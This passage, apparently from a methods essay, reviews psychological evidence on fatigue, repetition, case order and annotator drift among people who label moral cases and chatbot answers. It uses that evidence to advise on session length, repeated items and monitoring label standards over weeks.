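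Experiments give this prediction mixed support. In 2008 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his co-authors had people judge such dilemmas while watching for digits on a screen. The extra task made people slower to approve of the sacrifice, but they approved just as often. In 2019 Shane Timmons and Ruth Byrne tired some participants with a demanding mental task before asking about killing one person to save five. The tired participants found the killing less permissible than rested participants did, but only when the question focused on the killing rather than the lives saved. Both experiments used extreme dilemmas and strained people with a separate task. They make it plausible that strain shifts judgments in one direction, but they can't show what effect a hundred ordinary judgments in a row would have.

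A larger literature concerns decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. Its most famous example comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) recounts that judges were 60 percentage points more likely to grant parole at the start of a session or just after a break than at the end of one. Critics have since proposed explanations other than fatigue.

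Shroff and Vamvourellis examined 96,318 decisions by 41 American judges about whether to release defendants before trial. After adjusting for the charges, criminal records and other differences between cases, they found that release rates fell by about six percentage points before lunch and again before dinner. The rates did not rise after the meals, as they should have if food and a break restore judgment, and they stayed nearly constant for the rest of each shift.

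The laboratory evidence for decision fatigue has also weakened. The idea draws on a theory that self-control depends on a limited mental resource. According to the podcaster McKinney in *How to beat decision fatigue*, two large attempts to reproduce the results supporting that theory found no effect, one with 23 laboratories and over 2,000 people and the other with 36 laboratories and 3,500 people.

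Evidence of decision fatigue in real workplaces is still mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found clear evidence of an effect in 45% of the quantitative tests they reviewed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate when they issued many in a day. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, found that bank staff approved fewer loans at midday and more again later in the day, which doesn't fit a steady build-up of fatigue unless the staff recovered in between.

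Time of day is a poor stand-in for tiredness because the cases also change over the day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Physicians granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., and the researchers attribute the drop to decision fatigue. But soldiers who feel too ill to work may come early. The researchers also measured two outcomes that were each limited to a single diagnosis, antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain, and neither showed a consistent trend over the day.

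The strongest test avoids this problem by comparing tired and fresh people at the same hour. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, some nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and others for 0.6 hours, and the system gave both groups calls from the same queue. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the data. They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to give their own most common rating more often.

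Neither happened to any notable degree. In 9,648 calls, the tired nurses' ratings were higher by 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the data favored no effect over the predicted one by a factor of 22. The share of calls given the highest rating did rise from 14.8% around eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight, which could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to changes in who calls and why.

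A normal working day therefore probably doesn't badly impair the judgment of trained people who take their work seriously. This is less certain for labelers. The nurses had software to guide them and a patient on the phone, while a crowdworker may have neither guidance nor any sign that a careless click matters.

### From candidates and hotel rooms to moral cases

Some moral tasks closely resemble the candidate experiments. Choices in the kidney studies took only seconds each, so a session of 60 pairs could take under ten minutes. Comparing chatbot answers is much slower. At 250 words a minute, reading two 400-word answers takes over three minutes, and 30 such comparisons take more than an hour and a half. Designers should therefore plan sessions by minutes and words as well as by number of judgments.

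Bansak and colleagues warn that choices in less familiar areas may tire people sooner than choices between politicians do. Most people support a party or at least know what the parties stand for, but few have already decided whether a chatbot should help a user read a partner's messages. Krosnick's account implies that people will satisfice more on such questions from the start.

People judging moral cases can also take shortcuts that look like principles. A tired participant can save the younger patient every time, and a tired labeler can always prefer a refusal. Researchers can't detect these habits by checking answers against a party label or a known fact, and some of the kidney participants may have used such a shortcut. The candidate and hotel results therefore support sessions of about 30 short, familiar comparisons, but they are only a starting point for longer texts and harder questions.

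### When a longer session pays

A longer session can be worthwhile even if the answers get worse, provided the errors are random. Suppose people are nearly evenly split on a case and a share $f$ of answers are coin flips. The coin flips shrink the observed margin by a factor of $1-f$, and correcting for this magnifies the sampling error by $1/(1-f)$. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of answers, $n$ answers carry as much information as

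$$n_{\text{clean}} = n(1-f)^2$$

clean ones. Thirty answers with 10% coin flips are worth $30 \times 0.9^2 \approx 24$ clean answers, which beats a flawless session of 20.

Extending the session to 60 answers would still help if 20% of the second thirty were coin flips. The average rate would then be 15%, and the 60 answers would be worth about 43 clean ones. Even if the developer weighted all the answers equally, adding the second thirty would do harm only if more than about 63% of them were coin flips. No study described above found a rate close to that from session length alone. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the rate of coin flips well enough to correct for it.

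Directional errors, by contrast, do not average out with more answers. Suppose that 5% of answers become an automatic "harmless". If people are evenly split, the share of "harmful" answers drops from 50% to 47.5%, however many people answer. An estimate from 400 unbiased answers has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a million answers with this bias would be about as far off as 400 unbiased ones typically are.

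Long sessions also have a cost unrelated to tiredness, which is that one person's answers resemble each other. A cautious labeler is cautious throughout. Andersson and colleagues allowed for this among nurses with a standard formula, in which $m$ answers from one person are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With their planning value of 0.05, 30 answers from one person are worth 12 independent ones and 60 are worth 15. No number of answers from one person is worth more than 20. If OpenAI's forty contractors had the same $\rho$ and made 800 judgments each, their 32,000 judgments would reveal about as much about people's general level of caution as asking 780 people once.

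This penalty applies to averages over many cases, such as the overall share of replies that people call harmful. It doesn't apply to the verdict on a single case, where each person gives one answer, or to modeling one person's views, which requires many answers from that person. A developer who wants to know what people in general think should usually recruit another person rather than collect more judgments from the same people, unless recruiting and training that person costs several times as much as the extra judgments.

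### Breaks, pay and limits

There is little evidence that breaks improve tired labelers' judgments. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses' ratings just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes in busy stretches of work and found no sign of the predicted change. The American judges' release rates didn't change after meals either. Splitting a task into separate sittings can also make people less likely to finish it. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer people completed two 15-minute surveys than a single 30-minute one. Labelers should still get breaks, because tiredness is unpleasant whether or not it shows in the data.

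Pay per task rewards speed, and rejecting poor work more strictly may not offset this. Hata and colleagues compared two thresholds with 1,134 workers who checked descriptions of images. To be sure of payment, workers had to get either 96% or 70% of recent check items right, and half of them could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The 96% threshold mainly changed who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it. This kind of selection is risky for moral questions, because check items with debatable answers would drive out people who disagree with the developer.

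The experiment kept pay constant at about $6 an hour, so it can't show whether paying by the hour would make people more careful. In the Austrian survey, offering a €25 voucher instead of a €10 one made no significant difference to the effect of length. Early screening has better support than hourly pay or larger rewards. Hata and colleagues used workers' first five tasks to predict their accuracy at the end of their time on the job, with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing the overall average for everyone.

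Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne (2020) that a survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes and at most 20 to 28. These preferences are better evidence of whom a developer can recruit than of when answers get worse. In Galešić and Bošnjak's experiment, 75% of people started a survey announced as ten minutes long and 62% started one announced as thirty. A long session may therefore attract an unusually patient group.

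A developer can find a better limit by running a pilot with longer sessions than planned and showing each person the cases in random order. If margins shrink late in the session but verdicts on the same cases don't become milder or harsher, the developer can keep the session length and allow for the noise. If the verdicts do shift, the developer should first check whether one answer option takes less effort than the others, and shorten the session if removing that option doesn't help.

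## Whether to show people the same case again

Even in a short session, a labeler may see the same case twice. Developers repeat cases deliberately to measure consistency, and may also repeat them by accident when they reuse old prompts. The second answer may differ from the first even if the labeler is rested and attentive, because people tend to judge a wrong less harshly when they have read about it before. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect.

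### How large the effect is

In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) found that people rated wrongs as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description. The seven experiments collected 73,265 answers from 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. The wrongs included business misconduct, sharing fake news and everyday misdeeds.

In most experiments of this kind, participants first read a random half of the cases and answer a filler question about each, such as how interesting it is. After a short distraction, they rate all the cases, old and new, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the early cases are chosen at random for each person, an average difference in ratings between old and new cases must come from the repetition.

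Seeing a case just once before can make people judge it slightly less harshly. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) showed 796 Americans political headlines that were plainly labeled as false and asked how unethical it would be to publish them. The average rating was 77.1 for new headlines and 75.7 for headlines they had seen once before. In another experiment with 138 people, four earlier readings lowered the average from 70.4 to 66.4.

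The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 American crowdworkers five headlines a day for 15 days. Many described corporate wrongs, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants earned five cents each time they replied with how interesting a headline was. Eight false headlines arrived between one and 15 times each. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the wrongs in these eight headlines and eight new ones were. The wrongs they had seen before averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Only three of the 607 people guessed that the study linked repetition to moral judgment.

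A different team found a similar shift with flattering stereotypes, which are much milder than corporate crime. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed 90 people stereotypes such as "Women are nurturing" for two seconds each, then asked them to rate how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the group. The evidence is modest, since the data fitted an effect only 2.4 times better than no effect.

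The table adds two experiments from 2025, in which participants read about each wrong twice before rating it.

| What people rated | Participants | Earlier readings | New | Repeated | $d_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a false headline | 796 | 1 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 0.15 |
| Publishing a false headline | 138 | 4 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 0.26 |
| Corporate wrongs, by text message | 607 | 1 to 15 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 0.12 |
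| Corporate wrongs, several headline versions | 1,003 | 2 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 0.11 |
| Corporate wrongs, identical headline | 807 | 2 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 0.15 |
| Applying a flattering stereotype | 90 | 1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 0.27 |

The last column, $d_z$, divides the average within-person difference by the standard deviation of those differences. Nobody came to think that the repeated wrongs were fine, but if the differences follow a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 0.12 means that about 55% of people rated them more mildly and 45% more harshly.

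A shift this small can still matter for borderline cases. In the experiment with 1,003 people, ratings of any one wrongdoing had a standard deviation of about 29 points. If half of all people would call a case wrong, and repetition lowered everyone's rating by the 1.87 points found in that experiment, about 47.5% would call it wrong. Hardly any verdicts would change for cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

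The later rating may be no worse than the first, because surprise may exaggerate a first reaction. But the acts didn't change between readings, so the gap in ratings between repeated and new cases has no moral basis. If a developer repeats some cases and averages all the answers, the model will learn that those cases are slightly less wrong than the rest.

### Why a repeated wrong seems milder

Effron's main explanation is that feelings weaken with repetition. People are less angry when they read about a wrong again, and they judge the act partly by their anger. In the text-message study, lower anger statistically accounted for 0.97 points of the estimated 1.43-point drop.

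A second explanation is that a familiar wrong seems more common, and people judge common behavior less harshly. Participants in the text-message study rated repeated wrongs as less unusual, but this accounted for only 0.25 points. Effron's earlier experiments gave the idea mixed support.

The third explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take in something they have met before. Fluent statements feel truer, and Effron and Raj suggested that spreading a false headline seems less bad when the headline feels true. They tested 296 people without telling them that the headlines were false, and repetition lowered condemnation by 4.6 points. The drop shrank to 2.0 points when Effron and Raj adjusted for how accurate, likeable and popular participants found each headline. So beliefs about accuracy and popularity may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

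Fluency explains the results for corporate wrongdoing less well, because people should judge a wrong more harshly when they believe it really happened. Repeating the headlines raised their average truth rating from 47 to 51 out of 100 but lowered their unethicality rating. Pillai and colleagues speculate that people explain away real wrongs to keep believing the world is just. Perceived truth accounted for only 0.08 points of the drop in unethicality ratings, and its direct link to those ratings was not statistically significant.

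These breakdowns don't prove that feeling less anger makes people judge an act less harshly. The same person rated both their anger and how unethical the act was for each headline in the same survey, and someone who has come to see an act as less wrong may report less anger for that reason.

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, provide a stronger test because they changed one of the possible causes. They propose that hearing about a wrong from several sources has two opposite effects. It dulls the reader's feelings, but it also suggests that the wrong is infamous, which makes it seem worse. In most of their experiments, the dulling had the stronger effect. When they showed participants that each repeated wrong had drawn more than a million negative reactions, feelings still weakened, but people no longer condemned the repeated wrongs less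 than the new ones. A developer who shows labelers how other people voted may therefore shift their judgments, in addition to any shift caused by repetition.

The experiments with 1,003 and 807 people come from the online supplement to this paper. The larger one repeated an earlier experiment but left out questions about feelings, since those questions might have drawn attention to the theory. Ratings still fell, so the effect doesn't depend on asking people how angry they are. This experiment measured only unethicality, so the evidence about mechanism comes from the main paper.

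### Asking people to judge by reason

If weaker anger causes the effect, the effect should disappear when people set their anger aside. It did disappear among participants whom Effron told to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion. This supports the explanation based on feelings more directly than the statistical breakdowns do.

A similar experiment gave a less clear result. Effron and Raj told some of 761 participants to think hard, ignore their gut feelings and type two reasons before rating each headline. The others had to follow their first instinct. Four earlier readings lowered ratings by 2.8 points in the instinct group and by 1.4 points in the deliberating group. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant, but it became significant when the researchers left out headlines that participants had mistaken for true. Effron and Raj judged the evidence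 insufficient to establish a difference. Deliberation probably weakens the effect of repetition, but a developer can't count on it to remove that effect.

The instruction to deliberate also made people rate headlines about four points more harshly overall, a larger shift than repetition caused in either group. A developer who wants reasoned judgments should therefore give the instruction for every case, because adding it only to repeated cases would replace the distortion from repetition with a larger one.

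Making people feel accountable doesn't seem to reduce the effect of repetition. In the experiment with 807 people, half imagined that anyone on social media could see their ratings. Repetition lowered their ratings by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 points among people who expected their ratings to stay confidential. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted a smaller effect in the public group.

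### Experienced participants

Most of the people in these experiments were used to surveys but new to the cases. Mattavelli and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks on the recruitment site Prolific and had not taken part in their related studies. Pillai and colleagues also excluded participants from their earlier studies. These precautions are sensible for an experiment, but they leave out regular crowdworkers who have already seen the same trolley problem in many studies.

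Earlier participation can change results for a long time. In 2015 Jesse Chandler and co-authors had people complete the same 12 experiments twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The differences between experimental conditions were markedly smaller in the second round, especially when people were in a different condition the second time. The tasks came from psychology in general, so the result doesn't show whether experienced people judge moral cases more mildly or more harshly.

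The text-message study gives a rough idea of what many exposures might do to ratings. The best-fitting curve was logarithmic, so every doubling of the number of readings lowered ratings by about 0.55 points. Ratings would be about 2.2 points lower at the sixteenth reading than at the first, and about 3.1 points lower at the fiftieth if the curve continued that far. The curve also explains why Effron had found no clear difference between two and six readings, because it predicts a drop of only 0.9 points between them.

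Experienced workers may also remember what they answered last time. If they repeat it without thinking, they will look fast and consistent, and a developer who selects for consistency will keep them. Developers can easily ask at the end of the task whether a case was familiar, though people forget. New cases are safer than famous dilemmas because workers are less likely to have seen them before.

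### People who label distressing material

Labelers who sort violent or abusive text for a living may see hundreds of descriptions of the same kind of cruelty, though they rarely see the same description 16 times.

In January 2023 *TIME* reported on Kenyan workers who had labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, and those it interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. That is reason enough to limit exposure and offer support, even if the labels are just as good. But a developer can't tell from these accounts whether the labels got worse. A distressed labeler may become more alert to abuse and mark more of it, a desensitized one may mark less, and either may still apply a written rule correctly.

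The headline experiments can't settle this because they compare repeated and new wrongs rated by the same person. If two weeks of corporate scandals had made participants less angry about all corporate wrongs, they would have rated the new headlines more mildly too, and the difference between new and repeated headlines would not have reflected that part of the change. Measuring it would require a comparison with people who had received no scandals.

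A developer can make this comparison by giving experienced labelers and newcomers the same unfamiliar cases. But people who stay in such a job for a year may have been less sensitive from the start, so random assignment matters here too. The developer could take new recruits who have agreed to see either distressing or ordinary material, randomly assign them to one or the other for a few weeks, and then have everyone judge the same small set of cases.

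### How to repeat a case when you have to

Designers need to repeat questions to calculate a flip rate, but the second answer isn't independent of the first. A milder reaction the second time can make people change their answers even when their considered view hasn't changed. Conversely, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent.

How easily people notice a repeat depends on the material. In the experiment with 807 people, 97% noticed that some headlines were repeated. But in the political surveys that repeated a choice between two candidates, none of the thousands of participants reported noticing. People are probably less likely to notice a repeated table of features than a repeated vivid story.

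The simplest protection is to train the model on first answers and use second answers only to measure consistency. Then the repetition can't affect the training data, unless the labeler has already seen the case elsewhere. It makes sense to train on a second answer when the labeler gives a relevant reason for changing their mind.

A few repeats per labeler are enough for most purposes. If forty labelers each see five cases twice, the developer has 200 pairs of answers. With a true flip rate of 14%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if labelers differ a lot. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem in the whole group, though five pairs give little information about any one labeler. Spreading repeats over many cases works better than showing one case ten times, because later repeats lower ratings further and add little information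 about other cases.

There is less evidence about how long to wait before repeating a case. In the text-message study, the drop was about half as large as in similar laboratory experiments, even though people saw many of the headlines more times. The gaps between readings may have reduced the drop, but so may participants' distractions and the researchers' warning that some headlines might be familiar. Pillai and colleagues spread some repeats over the two weeks and bunched others together at the end, but they didn't compare the two schedules because the bunched headlines were also the most recent. Their study therefore shows that an effect can remain after a day or more, but not whether waiting three days is better than waiting one.

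A gap of about a week is a reasonable starting point, mainly because people will have forgotten more of their answers than after a shorter gap. A developer who wants to measure carelessness should prefer days to months, because longer gaps give people more time to change their minds for good reasons.

Rewording a case probably reduces the effect of repetition but doesn't remove it. In the experiment with 1,003 people, each wrong was described in three versions of a headline, from three news outlets, and repetition lowered ratings by 1.9 points. In the experiment with 807 people, the same headline appeared each time, supposedly shared by different social media users, and ratings fell by 3.1 points. The difference is barely larger than chance would easily produce, and the experiments also differed in other details. Brady and Effron attribute the smaller average effect in their experiments,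 compared with Effron's earlier ones, to the signal of infamy. But the identical headline lowered ratings about as much as in those earlier experiments, which had no such signal, so changing the version may also have mattered.

Rewording a case can introduce its own error. In the experiment with 1,003 people, one set of headline versions drew ratings about two points lower than another. That gap could be due to chance, but it is as large as the effect of repetition. A designer should keep every morally relevant fact, change only names and phrasing, and randomize which version comes first. Differences in wording then won't push the second answers in a consistent direction, although they may still raise the flip rate.

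To test whether repetition changes people's answers, each case needs some raters who see it only once. A designer can show person A the first fifty cases twice and the next fifty once, and do the opposite for person B. In the second sitting, each case then gets ratings from people who have seen it before and people who haven't. Comparing those ratings controls for the day and for tiredness, which simply comparing first and second answers would not.

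The test needs a lot of data because the effect is small. If ratings vary as much as they did in the experiment with 1,003 people, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift requires about 2,500 ratings of repeated cases and 2,500 of new ones. A pilot with a hundred answers can rule out a huge effect but will usually miss one of the size in the table.

### Comparing two AI answers

Developers can't simply apply the results for wrongdoing headlines to comparisons of chatbot answers. Participants in most of these experiments rated acts that already seemed very wrong, while many pairs of chatbot answers arouse no anger that repetition could reduce. Participants also rated one act at a time, whereas a labeler compares two answers. A change that affects both answers equally cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

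Repetition may not change the ratings of two answers equally. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague's accent, and one answer is a cruel joke and the other a polite refusal. Repetition could make the joke less shocking without making the refusal any better or worse. To use invented numbers, if the refusal leads by one unit, 73% of labelers choose it. If the joke gains 0.1 units from familiarity, that share falls to 71%. A shift in ratings could change preference data in this way.

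A labeler may also compare an answer they have already seen in other pairs with one they are seeing for the first time. Effron and Raj showed participants six of twelve headlines four times each, then asked them to choose four of the twelve to share with people in a later study. Participants chose an average of 2.25 familiar headlines, compared with the 2 expected by chance. Choosing what to share is different from judging which answer is better, but the result gives developers a reason to avoid pairing a familiar answer with a new one.

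Another difference could make the effect smaller in labeling. Participants in the headline experiments answered questions such as how interesting a headline was during the first readings, while a labeler judges the case from the start. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that repetition increases the credibility of news headlines less when people initially focus on accuracy. Perhaps making a moral judgment at the first reading similarly reduces the effect of repetition on later moral judgments. But people might also remember their first answer and repeat it even when they would now decide differently.

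A developer can test this with the rotated design. Newcomers first mark which answer in each pair is more offensive or harmful. Other labelers then choose between the answers, some for the first time and some a week after their first choice, with the sides swapped at random. If repeat labelers choose the more harmful answer more often, repetition is shifting the data. An 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 47% would require about 4,400 first choices and 4,400 repeat choices. If that is too expensive, the developer should train only on first choices.

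## How to order the cases and keep standards steady over weeks

Even if labelers never see the same case twice, one case can change how they judge another. A rude reply may seem harmless after a death threat but harmful among polite ones. Over weeks, these effects can also shift the standard a labeler applies to every case.

### Contrast and consistency

Judging one case can push the next judgment away from the first or pull it closer. In a contrast effect, a mild wrong looks milder after a grave one. But someone who has just condemned one act may feel bound to condemn a similar act they would otherwise have excused, because they want to appear consistent.

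*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a labeler who scored how subjective texts were and noticed a contrast effect in their own scores. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the labeler tended to score the next ones lower than they might have after more objective texts.

Professionals who decide about real people show a similar pattern. In 2016 the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that American asylum judges were slightly less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, regardless of the merits of the case. They attribute this mainly to a mistaken belief that long runs of the same answer are unlikely, but its effect on the data would look much like contrast.

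Order also matters when labelers answer several questions about one case. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and co-authors in which people marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. They called 46.6% of the tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Neither figure is the true rate, and a developer who swaps the questions halfway through a project will record a change in the rate of hate speech even if the tweets are similar throughout. In 2024 Beck and co-authors reported that the order of the tweets also affects the labels.

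### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

The clearest evidence that people tend to keep later judgments consistent with earlier ones comes from trolley problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two other groups, even though many philosophers have thought about these cases for years.

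A larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can push a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into its path, and in the Drop case, someone can pull a lever that drops a person in front of it. Everyone rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

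| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The average rating of each case moved toward that of the case before it, and the rating for Switch moved the most, crossing the midpoint of 4 from mildly good to mildly bad. When participants saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when they saw Push first.

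The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when they saw Switch first, and 56% did when they saw it second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

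Hiring experts or asking labelers to think harder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The effect may not be as large in ordinary labeling, because the experiment put two closely matched cases side by side. It should be smaller in a batch of unrelated chatbot replies, but might be just as large in a batch with ten variants of one prompt.

The order of specific cases may also affect answers to general questions. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed a principle that distinguishes Push from Switch if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. The 2015 study didn't reproduce this result. Designers who want people's views on principles can ask for them in a separate session to avoid this risk.

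### When wrongs become rare

The mix of cases matters as well as the order. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) that people widen a category when its instances become rarer. They first showed this with colored dots, where participants started to call some purple dots blue when blue dots became rare.

For one of their seven studies, which concerned ethics, the researchers wrote short proposals for experiments on human volunteers and had several hundred crowdworkers rate whether each should go ahead. They used the average ratings to pick 113 ethical proposals, 80 ambiguous ones and 80 unethical ones. In one ambiguous proposal, participants receive a plant that supposedly relieves itching but actually causes it.

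In one experiment, 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board and each approved or rejected 240 proposals. Half of them saw ethical, ambiguous and unethical proposals equally often throughout. For the other half, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third in the first 96 trials to about 4% in the last 72. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning. The students with a steady mix did not, even though they judged just as many proposals, so fatigue and practice can't explain the difference.

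Warnings may not help much. In the dot studies, the effect remained when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed and paid them to stay consistent. They didn't test these remedies on ethical judgments, though they told the students that the mix of proposals might vary. Gilbert said in a press release on Medical Xpress (2018) that no one yet knew how to prevent the effect. The ethics result comes from one group of students, and in FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher has nominated the work for replication.

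Developers create these conditions when they make a model safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labelers check 1,000 answers from an old model, of which 300 are clearly harmful, 300 borderline and 400 fine. They mark as harmful all the clearly harmful answers and 30% of the borderline ones, 390 in total. The next model gives 50 clearly harmful answers and 300 borderline ones. By the old standard, labelers would mark 140 of them. If they now mark half of the borderline answers, they will mark 200, and the developer will underestimate the improvement. A model trained on the new labels will also learn to avoid more borderline answers, including some useful ones.

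When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue. Similarly, labelers could call fewer borderline answers harmful when a developer sends them a batch from red-teaming, which contains unusually many harmful answers.

### Four reasons a label rate changes

If labelers mark 30% of answers harmful in March and 33% in April, the cases, the instructions or the staff may have changed, or there may be annotator drift, meaning that the same people are applying a different standard.

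Changes to instructions are easy to overlook later. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical texts about prion disease, lists changes its two annotators made to their guidelines during the project. At first they didn't label "died" and "death" as complications of the disease, but later they did. Anyone comparing early and late labels would find more complications in the late ones, although the annotators hadn't become more sensitive to them.

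Recent evidence of drift comes from a project whose annotators stayed the same. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Disagreement was no more likely on longer tweets or when annotators worked faster.

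The best predictor of agreement was the time between labels. Agreement was 0.98 when all three people labeled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the delay may not have caused the disagreement. Three people who labeled a tweet in the same minute were probably working together and may have talked. The delays were also much longer in the last batch than in the first two, so anything else that lowered agreement over the project would produce the same pattern.

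Abdulmumin and colleagues also found longer runs of the same label in later batches, which they interpret as annotators working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But randomly shuffling the dataset's labels would give runs of about 1.6, so a batch with a more uneven mix of tweets could explain part of the increase.

Sometimes a standard changes suddenly instead of drifting. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate stayed steady within each batch. Eighty hidden repeats were too few to explain the jump, since only two of this person's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back.

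A stable average can also hide large changes in a few people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labeled 200 images and were right 94.9% of the time on average. Eighteen of them lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half of the session and the second. Such people are easy to find because the images have correct answers. Most contested moral cases have none, so a developer needs something else to compare judgments against.

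### A fixed set of cases

A developer can separate the four causes by having labelers judge the same set of cases every week, mixed in with the new ones. In this invented example, the set contains 50 cases and ten of the original labelers stay throughout:

| Week | What happened | New cases marked harmful | Fixed set, original staff | Fixed set, new staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labeling starts | 30% | 40% | – |
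| 2 | An updated model gives fewer harmful answers | 24% | 40% | – |
| 3 | New instructions count insults as harmful | 29% | 48% | – |
| 4 | Newcomers replace half of the staff | 31% | 48% | 56% |
| 5 | Nothing | 33% | 54% | 56% |

The rate for new cases rises by only three points over the five weeks, which hides several larger changes. In week 2, the fixed set stays at 40%, so the drop in the rate for new cases comes from the cases themselves. In week 3, the original staff mark more of the fixed set because of the new instructions. In week 4, the original staff's rate holds steady while the newcomers are stricter. Only the rise from 48% to 54% in week 5 comes from the same people changing their standard, because their cases and instructions were the same as the week before.

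Week 3 is less certain than the table suggests, because the original staff's standard could have shifted that same week. The developer can check this by having those staff label a random half of the fixed set just before the new instructions arrive and the other half just after. The causes can also interact. If harmful answers became rare in week 2, that may be why the staff widened their standard by week 5.

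The ten original labelers give 500 pairs of answers from one week to the next. With a flip rate of 14%, the standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{0.14/500}$, or 1.7 percentage points, so a six-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, people who see the same 50 cases every week may remember their answers, which would hide drift. They may also react less strongly to a familiar wrong, which would look like drift. A safer design is to fix a pool of several hundred cases, divide it at random into weekly sets and give each labeler the sets in a different order. Each labeler then sees each case once, and every week draws on the same pool. Weekly comparisons are less precise with this design, because the difference between two separate random samples of 500 answers has a standard error of up to 3.2 points.

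Developers have to plan ahead to measure how stable people's answers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to do this.

### Letting an algorithm choose the next question

Some developers use active learning instead of a fixed order. An algorithm picks each question by how informative the answer is likely to be, with the aim of learning someone's views from fewer questions. For the kidney choices, it would fit a rough model of how much weight a person gives to each feature, ask about the pair of patients most likely to improve that model, and refit the model after each answer.

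The Bradley–Terry formula explains why this tends to select unstable cases. If a person chooses A with probability $p$, the information that one answer gives about the difference between the two scores is $p(1-p)$. The flip rate is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice as large. The same quantity also determines how far a small push from an earlier case moves the answer:

| Chance of choosing A | Information from one answer | Flip rate | Effect of a 0.2-unit push toward A |
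|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | +5.0 points |
| 73% | 0.20 | 39% | +3.7 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 18% | +1.7 points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% | +0.2 points |

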